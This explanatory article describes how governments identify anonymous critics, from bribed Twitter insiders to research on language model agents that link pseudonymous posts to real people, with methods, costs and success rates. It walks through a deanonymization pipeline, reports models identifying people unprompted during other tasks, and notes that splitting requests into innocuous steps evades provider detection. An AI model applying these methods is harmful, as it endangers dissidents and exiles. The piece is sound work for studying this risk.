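# State use of language model agents to identify dissidents and anonymous critics

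## How did states identify anonymous critics before language models?

Governments have long tried to find out who writes anonymous criticism of them. The internet gave critics an easy way to hide, since anyone can open an account on X, Reddit or Telegram under an invented name and reach a large audience. People do this to avoid prison, keep a job or protect relatives. Protecting relatives is a particular concern for exiles. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes how states try to quiet activists in exile by threatening family members who stayed behind.

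Since the mid-2020s, language model agents have offered a new way to identify anonymous critics. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that can search the web, run code and use other tools over many steps toward a goal. Given enough of a stranger's posts, it can sometimes work out who wrote them. How much this changes depends on what states could already do, how much it cost them, and which critics they thought were worth identifying.

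### The basic terms

A pseudonymous account uses a lasting name other than its owner's legal name. People who criticise a government from such accounts are usually called "anonymous critics", though the term is slightly loose. Unmasking, or deanonymization, means finding the owner's real identity. Linkage is unmasking by matching clues in the posts, such as a home town, a former employer or an odd spelling, to other records, without hacking the account or forcing the platform to hand over data.

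Linkage needs a candidate pool, the set of people or accounts among which the investigator looks for a match. Suppose police have 200 anonymous accounts and a list of 10,000 university employees, and 100 of the accounts belong to someone on the list. The base rate, the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool, is 50%. If the police name the owners of 50 accounts and get 45 right, their recall is 45% (45 of the 100 accounts they could have matched) and their precision is 90% (45 of the 50 names they gave). They now wrongly suspect the other five people they named.

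When a government targets critics who live abroad, researchers and UN officials call it transnational repression. The UN human rights office's definition, quoted by Harrison and Wisniak, covers anything a state does, directly or through others, to "deter, silence or punish" people who criticise it or speak up for human rights from abroad.

A model provider is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains a language model and offers access to it. To prevent misuse, providers train their models to refuse some requests, run automatic classifiers over the traffic, and investigate and ban accounts. These safeguards do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it on their own machine, where the provider can't monitor it.

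### Four routes to a name

The simplest way to identify an anonymous critic is to get records from the companies that hold them. A platform usually knows a user's email address, phone number and IP addresses, the numbers that mark where a device connected to the internet. Each of these can lead to a name, because a telecom company can often tell which subscriber had an IP address at a given minute and who registered a SIM card. At home, a government can order both the platform and the telecom company to hand over their records. US agencies can do so with an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that an agency issues without a judge's prior approval.

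A government depends more on a platform's cooperation outside its own territory. US law lets a platform disclose user data voluntarily when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Saudi police sent Twitter "emergency disclosure requests" under this rule in 2015. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), sworn by an FBI agent in the Saudi case, Twitter normally sent back the account's email address, the IP address used to create it, the phone's type, carrier and verified number, and 48 hours of login IP addresses. Twitter granted at least seven such requests between late May and mid-July 2015, some on the day they arrived. At least one had a plausible basis, since the account had posted pictures of an improvised bomb.

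If the company will not cooperate, a government can bribe one of its employees or plant one there. An insider can look up far more than the company would release, and the company may not notice for months.

Hacking lets a state identify a critic without the company's help. In phishing, the attacker tricks the target into typing a password into a fake login page or opening a malicious file, and so gets the inbox, the private messages and very often the owner's name. Spyware such as Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group, gives similar access to a phone. Both methods require a phone number, an address or at least an account that accepts messages, so hacking tends to follow a clue found some other way.

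The last method is to read an account's public posts. An analyst notes the places, photographs, friends and working hours that appear in them, and looks for the one person who fits all of it. This takes patience and some skill but no access to anything secret.

### Real-name rules

Some governments require people to identify themselves before they post. Under Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, online services must collect users' real identities before letting them post. Readers may see only a nickname, but the company has the real name and the police can ask for it.

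In July 2025 China introduced a national internet ID. A user proves their identity to a government app and receives a number and a certificate, which they can present to websites instead of a name. The scheme is officially voluntary. Hiding users' identities from websites helps protect them from data theft and commercial profiling, but the state can still identify them because it issues the number and keeps the record linking it to a person.

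Ekaterina Larina, a department head at Russia's digital ministry, said that work on deanonymizing internet users was continuing and that the ministry regarded it as part of information security, according to Ferra.ru's *Минцифры назвало деанонимизацию задачей безопасности* (2026). Larina wanted the same principles of responsibility to apply online as offline, and complained that the authorities cannot always find out who runs large accounts on social networks and messengers.

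That complaint marks the limit of real-name rules. They bind companies within a government's reach, and critics move to the ones outside it.

### Saudi Arabia's recruits inside Twitter

The best-documented case of a state using company insiders began in June 2014, when a group of Saudi entrepreneurs toured Twitter's San Francisco headquarters. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, arranged the tour. The visitors included Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. The record of the case comes mostly from the FBI's sworn allegations and the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024).

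They met again in London that December. Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with over a million followers that published allegations of corruption in the royal family. Binasaker then emailed Abouammo a dossier on the account. Over the next weeks Abouammo repeatedly opened the account's confidential record in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more transfers of $100,000 came in July 2015 and January 2016, after Abouammo had left the company.

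Nobody recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he looked up, but "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence", on which the jury convicted him.

The evidence on the second employee, Ali Alzabarah, shows more about method, although no court has tested it at trial. Alzabarah was an engineer whose job was to keep the site running. On May 14, 2015, he flew to Washington, where Binasaker was travelling with a Saudi delegation, and stayed less than twelve hours. Within a week he began opening user records. By November he had looked at more than 6,000 accounts, including at least 33 that Saudi police had also asked about through emergency requests. He opened about 5,500 of those accounts on a single day, June 14, when Wu thought he may have run bulk searches. His other lookups were fewer and more deliberate.

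On June 6, Alzabarah opened the records of four accounts within half an hour. About five hours later, the Saudi official saved a note about the same four accounts in his email. For one user, the note listed a probable name, an age of about 22, an IP address and the time of the last login, from an iPhone. It described a second user as moving between Turkey and Iraq, and a third as being in Turkey and sharing a Michigan State University account with a friend. It called the fourth "a professional" who encrypted his connection but had logged in without encryption once, twelve days earlier.

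That careless login, on May 25, shows why an insider was useful. Twitter answered a Saudi emergency request about the fourth account on May 30, but its standard answer covered only 48 hours of logins, so the Saudis would most likely never have seen the May 25 login through the official channel.

Alzabarah seems to have wanted security more than cash. In private notes he wondered whether he qualified for a reward that Saudi Arabia was offering for information on terrorism, and wrote that he wanted "a permanent position". When Twitter confronted him on December 2, 2015, he said he had acted out of curiosity. The next morning he left for Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and emailed his resignation during the flight. Within a month he was working under the same official, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

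The harm to users is harder to tie to particular lookups. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, ran an anonymous satirical account in Arabic. A Saudi court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and in October 2021, the Associated Press reported, an appeals court upheld the term along with a 20-year travel ban. His family believes his identity was among those leaked from Twitter, which is plausible, though the public record does not prove it. At Abouammo's sentencing, the sister of a Red Cross worker jailed over such an account testified that his captors had held him in solitary confinement, beaten him and given him electric shocks. Al-Sadhan and his sister Areej sued Twitter and Saudi Arabia in May 2023, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023). As of March 12, 2026, he was still in state custody at an unknown location and out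 of contact with his family, according to the page *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan* by the writers' organisation PEN America.

US prosecutors have tried only one of the three men they charged. When the charges became public in November 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice announced warrants for Alzabarah and an alleged go-between, Ahmed Almutairi, in *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, and said it believed both were in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison and ordered to forfeit $242,000, which equals the watch's asking price plus two of the three transfers.

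In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence. On June 11, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) and sent the case back, because prosecutors had tried Abouammo in San Francisco for forging an invoice at his home in Seattle while FBI agents waited downstairs. His foreign-agent and fraud convictions stand, according to the Miami Herald's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. He has been out of prison since June 2025.

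### Chinese police and the overseas accounts

China has blocked Twitter since 2009 and cannot enforce its real-name rules on the company. Chinese police have therefore turned to contractors to identify the owners of overseas accounts. In December 2021, The New York Times described a tender in which a Shanghai police branch sought fake accounts on foreign platforms and help tracing the people behind accounts of interest. Investigators call this tracing "touching the ground", meaning that it links a screen name to a person an officer can visit.

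In February 2024, someone posted hundreds of internal files from I-Soon, a Shanghai security contractor also known as Anxun, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, staff chats and product manuals. I-Soon, whose main customers were Chinese police and security agencies, claimed that one of its products could find the email address and phone number behind a Twitter account, read the account's private messages and post in its name. These sales claims are weak evidence that the product worked.

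The prices are better documented. In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight I-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The prosecutors alleged that the company had worked for at least 43 police and state security bureaus and charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

### Practical obscurity

At those rates a government has to choose its targets. An investigator could in principle unmask almost anyone, but unmasking everyone would cost too much. Privacy researchers call the resulting protection practical obscurity. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the data needed to identify people was never scarce. Latanya Sweeney showed decades ago that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov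 later matched "anonymous" Netflix ratings to public film reviews. But those techniques needed structured data, with the same kinds of entries in both datasets. Forum posts lack that structure, so a skilled person had to read them, and states reserved that work for high-value targets.

The labor needed to identify anonymous critics helped protect them. If a hypothetical country's police wanted to identify the people behind 100,000 accounts, and each account took five hours of reading, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 analysts working full time for a year. Many of the searches would still end without a name.

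The effort to identify the owner of @mujtahidd involved a dossier, a bribed manager, and then an engineer, Alzabarah, who opened the account's record on at least nine separate days. Two of those days were September 27 and 28, 2015. The owner reported the account hacked on the 28th, though Wu did not allege that Alzabarah's access led to the hack. The account had a million followers, so the people it embarrassed would go to great lengths to identify its owner. Someone with the same opinions and 200 followers was safe mainly because nobody would spend an afternoon identifying them.

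This protection could fail even then, wherever a state found a way to look people up in bulk. Real-name registration was one way. Another was Alzabarah's access to 5,500 records in under twelve hours. Most of the people in that batch were presumably of little interest to anyone in Riyadh. The effort of looking them up had protected them, and for one day that effort was close to zero. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models now reduce the effort for everyone, using the same clues a good investigator would notice, at between $1 and $4 a profile in their experiments.

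## How does a language model agent link an anonymous account to a person?

An agent collects clues from an account's posts and matches them to a person, as a human investigator would. Computer scientists had automated the matching well before language models, but their methods required someone to put the facts into a table first.

### Matching film ratings

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced subscribers' names with numbers but kept the films, star ratings and dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how to identify subscribers in the data. An attacker starts with a few films that someone has watched, perhaps from public reviews on the film site IMDb, and scores every Netflix record by how well it matches that information.

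Agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a popular one. Each film's weight is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 50 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 100,000. The program returns a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports that the person is not in the data.

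The method could single out 99% of records from eight ratings, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off, because few subscribers had similar histories. Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried it on a few dozen real IMDb users, a small sample because the site's terms restricted copying. They found two of them in the Netflix data, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best record. One user's private ratings suggested political and religious views that the public reviews had not revealed.

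The scoring works because Netflix and IMDb both record a film, a rating and a date. The scoring program could not use a blogger's comment such as "the submarine one was on again and the ending still annoys me", even though it also refers to a film and gives an opinion of it. When Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix method to people's careers, using a yes-or-no list of 332 attributes such as cities and employers, it ranked the right person first only 5.1% of the time.

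### From posts to a name in four stages

Lermen and colleagues use language models to match an anonymous account to a person from unstructured text, in four stages they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In a fictional example, Marta Velk is a water engineer who has moved from the country of Kestria to the port of Lindhaven. She blogs about corruption in the Kestrian government as "Winter Pier" and never gives her name, age or street. But over three years and 600 posts, she has used a word for drizzle that people say only in one Kestrian valley, complained that the number 9 tram stops short of the harbour, started a story with "when I was still at the Waterworks", and mentioned that she helps at a small puppet festival every August. The Kestrian security service wants to identify her and has a pool of 50,000 public profiles of Kestrians abroad.

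**Extract.** A model reads the posts and writes a short profile of their author. In one of Lermen and colleagues' experiments on Reddit, a simple filter dropped empty and very short comments, a model discarded the generic ones, and a stronger model condensed the rest into a list of details. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides similar work among four cooperating agents. For Winter Pier, the list would include the valley, the city, the former employer and the festival. She never named the valley or the city, so the model has to infer them from her regional word for drizzle and the kind of tram she describes.

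Each clue on its own fits many people besides Marta. Suppose that 4% of the 50,000 emigrants, or 2,000 people, come from the valley. If 3% of those live in Lindhaven, 60 remain, and if one in twenty of them worked at the Waterworks, three remain. Only one of the three helps at the festival. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and real ones often aren't. If people from the valley tend to follow each other to Lindhaven, 300 of them might live there, and the Waterworks clue would leave 15 suspects instead of three.

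**Search.** Comparing every post with every profile would be slow, so a model first converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The computer then finds the candidates whose lists are closest to Winter Pier's. This can match "The Waterworks" with "hydraulic engineer, Kestrian National Water", though the two share no word. Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts this way and kept the nearest 100. In a Reddit test, the true match was among the nearest 15 about 80% of the time, but the search could not reliably pick it out. For Winter Pier, the nearest profile might belong to a Lindhaven tram enthusiast, with Marta in fourteenth place.

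**Reason.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate, or none. A more capable model can then check that pair closely, which costs much less than having it read everything. Contradictions rule out some candidates. The tram enthusiast left Kestria as a child, so he or she can't have worked at the Waterworks. Another engineer moved away from Lindhaven two years ago, but Winter Pier complained about the tram last month. That leaves Marta and two former colleagues, and only Marta's profile has a photo of the festival's volunteers.

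In the **calibrate** step, the system assigns a confidence score to its answer and gives no answer if the score is below a threshold, as the Netflix program did when two scores were close. Lermen and colleagues also tried a tournament, in which a model repeatedly judges which of two proposed matches is more plausible until all the matches are ranked. The tournament works only with a large batch of accounts, so it is better suited to unmasking thousands of people than one.

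If Marta had never mentioned the festival, three engineers would fit equally well and a cautious system would name nobody. But the operator decides how certain the system must be before it gives names, and a security service might accept a list of three. Narayanan and Shmatikov had already counted a short "lineup" of candidates as a breach of privacy, since someone can pick out the right person by hand.

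The method can also start from a named person. In the Hacker News experiment, the starting point was a person's LinkedIn profile and the target was that person's pseudonymous account. A government could use the method to look for anonymous writing by someone it already distrusts.

### Searching the open web

An agent with a search engine doesn't need a prepared pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent a summary of an anonymous profile and let it search, propose candidates and check them against the evidence. For Winter Pier, such an agent might find the same name in a festival programme that thanks its volunteers and in an old conference list from the Waterworks.

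Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, showed that a description of someone's work can reveal who they are. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li had a model pick out the 24 that seemed to discuss published research, and an agent then searched for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. It was very confident about seven interviews, and Li accepted six of those matches after checking them by hand. Some of the matches were theses, which have a single author.

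An agent sometimes finds a person's name in search results and sometimes guesses the name first, then searches to confirm it. To distinguish the two, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and recorded whether the correct name appeared first in the search results or in the model's own queries. For Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the correct names were split about evenly between the two. Google's Gemini models found most of the names in the search results.

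Finding the right page was the hardest step. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified them 91% of the time, but even the best agent's searches returned the name for only 53% of the interviews. People with little information about them online are therefore harder to find, however well the model reasons. When the agents saw the right name but did not choose it, they usually named another specific person.

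### Names from the model's memory

A model can identify some people without any search because it was trained on a lot of their writing. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished draft and of a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It could not name friends of hers who publish little, but when given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group. People pick up habits of expression from their friends, so a wrong guess can still lead an investigator to the author's friends.

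Piper also found that the reasons the models gave for their guesses were often nonsense. A police officer who receives a name with a fluent explanation may trust the explanation even if it had nothing to do with how the model arrived at the name.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this recall on thousands of texts, without search or a list of candidates. The results depended heavily on how familiar the writer was to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the writer of any of 91 stories by people it did not know. For Reddit comments, the models had to give a username, which does not by itself identify a person but could connect a one-off anonymous text to an account with years of posts that contain more clues.

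An anonymous critic who has published nothing under their own name is fairly safe from being identified this way, but an exiled newspaper columnist with a secret second blog is not.

### Writing style and content

Piper's case seems to rest on style, such as sentence length, punctuation and favourite small words. Marta's clues are mostly content. Researchers who study authorship have usually tried to remove the effect of topic, so that two people writing about football aren't mistaken for one person. Lermen and colleagues instead relied mainly on what people say.

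Embeddings capture a text's content well but its style poorly. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested ways to tell whether a particular journalist had written a given news article. Half of the test articles were by the journalist. Comparing embeddings gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.50. The score rose to 0.62 when they computed features such as average word length, sentence length and punctuation and gave the model those numbers. The gain was modest, and the model, GPT-4.1, is from early 2025.

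Both writing style and personal details can identify an anonymous poster. If Marta has an AI system rewrite her posts, her sentence rhythms disappear, but the posts still mention the tram. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting gave only partial protection for this reason. If she instead cuts the tram, the Waterworks and the festival, her writing style is still there to match. Her word for drizzle is both kinds of clue, because it is a habit of speech and evidence of where she grew up.

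### Location from text and photographs

Location sharply narrows the pool of candidates, and people reveal it without naming a place. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), six models tried to work out where each of 1,697 people lived from a week of their public tweets from 2010, with usernames removed. For 135 of them, at least one model came within a kilometre.

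Most of the 135 had mentioned something explicit, such as a student hall, a venue or a street. Another 17 revealed their location through dialect, slang, transit lines, local events or sports teams, clues like Marta's drizzle and tram. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck. The models also tried to identify people in order to locate them, although nobody had asked them to identify anyone. When one user mourned a grandmother and gave her surname, two models searched for surname or family records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family, but their guesses were about 90 kilometres from the user's home.

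A photograph can also help link an account to a person. Platforms may strip the GPS coordinates from an uploaded picture, but models can still estimate the location from what it shows. *GeoCloak* (2026) presents a way to edit photos to mislead these models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Xiaoyu You, 2026) lists building styles, vegetation and light among the cues that models use. In Anthropic's tests on 6,000 outdoor photos, the best model's median error was 37 kilometres, close enough to suggest a city but usually not a street. Claude Mythos 5 correctly located a photo of the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town, while two weaker models mistook it for a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand.

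### Identification during innocent tasks

A model can also identify someone when the user has asked for something else. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with InferLink. Each case has two tables of ten records, one anonymous and one not, and exactly one person appears in both. The model gets the same tables with one of three requests. One is an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another is to find anyone who appears in both tables, and the third is to look for a named person.

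When asked the ordinary question, Claude 4.5 still identified the overlapping person in 14 to 16 of every 20 cases, depending on the type of clue. GPT-5 did so in at most five, but in at least 16 when asked to find a match. These figures show that identification can happen without any bad intent, but not how often it happens with messy real data, because the tables are tiny and contain one clean overlap by design. A Kestrian official might ask which complaints in exile blogs are most common among former state employees, attach the posts and a pension table, and get an answer that links Winter Pier to one row.

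Someone can split unmasking into steps such as summarising a blog, comparing two lists and ranking candidates. These are also everyday office tasks, so it is hard to infer intent from the requests, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect unmasking done this way.

### What state records add

So far the security service has used only public information, but its own records can give it a much better pool of candidates. When Zhang and Zhang's agent searched the web for 20 possible authors of a news article, its list included the right one 1.2% of the time. With a ready-made database of authors and samples of their work, it did so 78.1% of the time. They built that database from the same news collection as the test articles, which inflates the second figure, but the gap is very large.

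A national ID database gives the service a pool of candidates that includes nearly everyone, with their birthplaces and birth dates. Border records show who left, when, and who never came back. The ID database removes a protection that Marta might not know she had. If she had no public profile, she would be missing from the service's 50,000, and no amount of reasoning could find her there. But having no profile wouldn't keep her out of the ID database, so the base rate goes up.

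Phone data adds times and places. A SIM register connects a number to a name, and call records show which numbers were in contact, when, and through which mast. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. A critic still living in Kestria who writes about a power cut, a cousin's wedding and a late train may have revealed three such points. Ko and colleagues' agents could also link tables through shared details of this kind, such as when people started work or entered a restricted area.

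Marta's phone is on a foreign network that Kestria can't reach, but it can reach her mother's. If Marta writes that the line dropped twice when she called home on Sunday, the service can look for a matching call from abroad.

Seized phones can provide evidence that the public web lacks. When police arrest a friend of Marta's and unlock his phone, they get her number and years of private messages with her name attached. These messages contain samples of her writing and any mention of trams and puppets. Keeping quiet in public under her own name had protected her from being identified from a model's memory, but it doesn't keep police from finding her in a friend's chat history.

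Anthropic warns that models could help governments exploit data they already hold but have lacked the analysts to compare. Its tests included simulated protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, in which models had to work out which WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook accounts belonged to the same person. The posts were artificial and sometimes read that way, so the scores are better evidence of how the models rank than of how well they would do against real protesters.

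State records also supply the kind of structured data that the Netflix attack depended on. Once a model has reduced 600 blog posts to "born in the valley, worked at the Waterworks, emigrated", an ordinary database query can do much of the remaining work of identifying the author. But people use SIM cards registered to relatives, leave by unofficial routes, and work in jobs that no register lists, so a search can miss the right person or pick out the wrong one because their records happen to match.

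## How often do these methods succeed, and what do they cost?

To check whether an unmasking method works, researchers need to know who the anonymous person is. Real anonymous critics will not reveal themselves, and a published attempt to unmask one could get that person arrested. Nearly every experiment therefore uses a substitute, such as people who have published their identity, single accounts split in two, or invented writing. Success rates range from fewer than one in a thousand people targeted to nearly all of them, and much of that variation comes from how much information the researchers had about each person.

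### Naming people from the open web

Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that led straight to the person, such as a name, personal website or code repository. It kept universities, hobbies, local businesses and colleagues' names. An agent with a search engine then tried to identify each person from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% at 90% precision. It gave no name for nearly all the others.

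At $1 to $4 a profile, each correct name costs between $1.50 and $6. The hypothetical police force with 100,000 accounts to unmask, which would otherwise need 250 analysts for a year, could run the agent on all of them for $100,000 to $400,000. Officers would still have to check the names, and they would probably identify a much smaller share of the accounts, because people who advertise their careers on Hacker News are unusually easy to find. The same agent did worse on three smaller groups.

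| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with LinkedIn pages | 338 | 226 | 25 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| Software job seekers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Scientists interviewed by Anthropic | 33 | 9 | 2 |

The academics had usernames that revealed their real names, and the job seekers had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their résumés. With those identifiers removed, many of the job seekers' comments were general discussion of software that mentioned no employer or project to search for. The scientists came from the same published interviews that Li had studied, which have no list of real identities to check matches against. Lermen and colleagues judged those matches by hand, and counted two as wrong because details in the transcripts contradicted them.

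Once a security service has identified someone, compiling a fuller profile costs about as much as the identification did. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a profile from public sources, given a person's name and affiliation. It took less than ten minutes and $3 per person, and over 90% of the facts it gathered were correct.

### Matching within a fixed pool

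Open-web tests depend on a search engine that researchers can't inspect, so Lermen and colleagues also ran their four-stage method on fixed pools of accounts to see what the language model itself contributes. In the largest test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. Matching by embeddings alone, without a model to reason over the shortlist, found 4.4%, and the adapted Netflix method found 0.1%.

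The 45.1% recall is uncertain because it amounts to only about 445 correct matches. At 99% precision, that allows four or five errors, so a few more high-confidence errors would move the threshold a long way. When Lermen and colleagues varied the pool size in a separate analysis, recall at the same size and precision was 33.0%. At 90% precision, recall differed less between the two analyses, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

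At 90% precision, recall fell gradually as the candidate pool grew, from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated this trend to predict 45% recall with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The last figure would matter to a government with a national ID database, but it assumes a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested. An ID database entry also contains much less information about a person than a LinkedIn profile.

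The method did far worse with less information. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the main forum and in the smaller ones as separate accounts, and reduced each account to a list of films, estimated ratings and dates. The method matched only 8.5% of the pairs at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%.

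At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more. Nearly half of all the people tested had discussed only one, and the experiment left out everyone who had discussed none, so even 8.5% is a high estimate.

Another experiment imitated someone who abandons an account and opens a new one. Lermen and colleagues split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half, dropped the year in between, and looked for each later half among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. These users were prolific, with at least 100 comments in each half, and had no reason to change their habits. A critic who opens a new account to escape attention might avoid the old forums and subjects, and so be harder to match.

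Agents can also do the older kind of matching without anyone writing a program for it. Ko and colleagues gave agents the rating histories of 1,000 Netflix subscribers and a few ratings from one of them, with some stars and dates altered. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method.

That comparison makes the agent look a little better than it should. Ko and colleagues shifted the dates by up to 21 days, but the original method was set to tolerate only 14. With a tolerance of 21 days, the original method reached 60.2%. Claude 4.5 reached only 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time, so the agent's advantage there was that it needed only a plain-language request. The pool was also tiny compared with the 480,000 subscribers in the full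 dataset.

### Open-weight and closed models

The newest comparison suggests that open-weight models are close behind closed ones at linking accounts to people. This matters because the provider of a closed model can see such requests and block some of them, whereas a state can run an open-weight model on its own computers. In AgentDoxx, Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for search or reasoning, on their 822 artificial interviews. The five best named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. They were two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, two of Google's Gemini models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

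The five took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview on average. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Terra took 13 seconds per interview and still named 38.9% of the people.

These scores count an interview as solved if the right name appears anywhere on the model's list of candidates, so most of the listed names were wrong. But when Wen and Li kept only the names that the models had rated as high-confidence, precision for the six strongest configurations rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An investigator could apply the same filter at no cost.

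The models did worse without web search, but Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and a third open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still named between 15% and 28% of the people from memory. Kimi K3 gave confident answers for 12.3% of the interviews, down from 39.4%, and these were still right more than 93% of the time. But the names DeepSeek-V4 Flash rated most certain were right 99% of the time with search and 55% without it. A police unit running a model on an offline computer could therefore get good results or very misleading ones, depending on the model.

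The evidence for a near tie between open and closed models has some limits. Wen and Li did not test any of Anthropic's models, and they gave every model the same search tool, with at most ten searches. They also built the interviews from facts on public web pages about each person, so there was always something to find. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones, but interviews that sound natural can still be easier to trace than real ones.

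Anthropic found a wider gap in tests that included more careful targets. Its 200 account-linkage tasks used invented protest movements and had three levels of difficulty. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on the hard ones, which had more irrelevant material and personas who hid their tracks better. Claude Mythos Preview did best at every level.

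The median task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a person 2.5 hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. No human analysts did the tasks, so the comparison shows how much reading time a model saves but not whether it reaches better conclusions.

The gap between the models also depended on the type of evidence. When the models estimated where people lived from a week of tweets, the median error was 20 kilometres for Mythos Preview, 26 for Kimi K3 and 31 for GLM 5.2. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 kilometres. With photographs, Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, about ten times that of Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photos within a kilometre, compared with 23.7% for Mythos Preview. The share placed within a kilometre matters more to an investigator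 who has many pictures and needs only one recognisable street.

### Results on real records

Success rates drop sharply when researchers have not selected people for being easy to find. Wen and Li also ran an agent on all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, only a small part of which were with scientists. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of these named the published interview collection instead of a person. After repeated runs, Wen and Li kept matches for 43 interviews (3.4%), most of them because the agent had named the same person in at least three of four attempts.

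Part of the gap between 3.4% and 48% comes from this strict rule and the smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Another part probably comes from the interviewees, since most people's work leaves less of a public trail than a scientist's. Even the 43 are uncertain, because runs can agree on a wrong name.

Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent identified one person, and they could confirm the match because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 users. They had no such check in a second test, which used search histories that AOL released in 2006. They picked 40 long histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, the agent named a person and public evidence supported the match. Ko and colleagues chose the records for their clues, so both results are best read as proof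 that such identifications can happen, not as success rates.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied people who switch to an anonymous chatbot service. They tried to match each later conversation to earlier ones with a known author. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of 500 to 1,500 ordinary users. At that setting, the method also wrongly matched 10% of the people in the test who had no earlier conversations on record.

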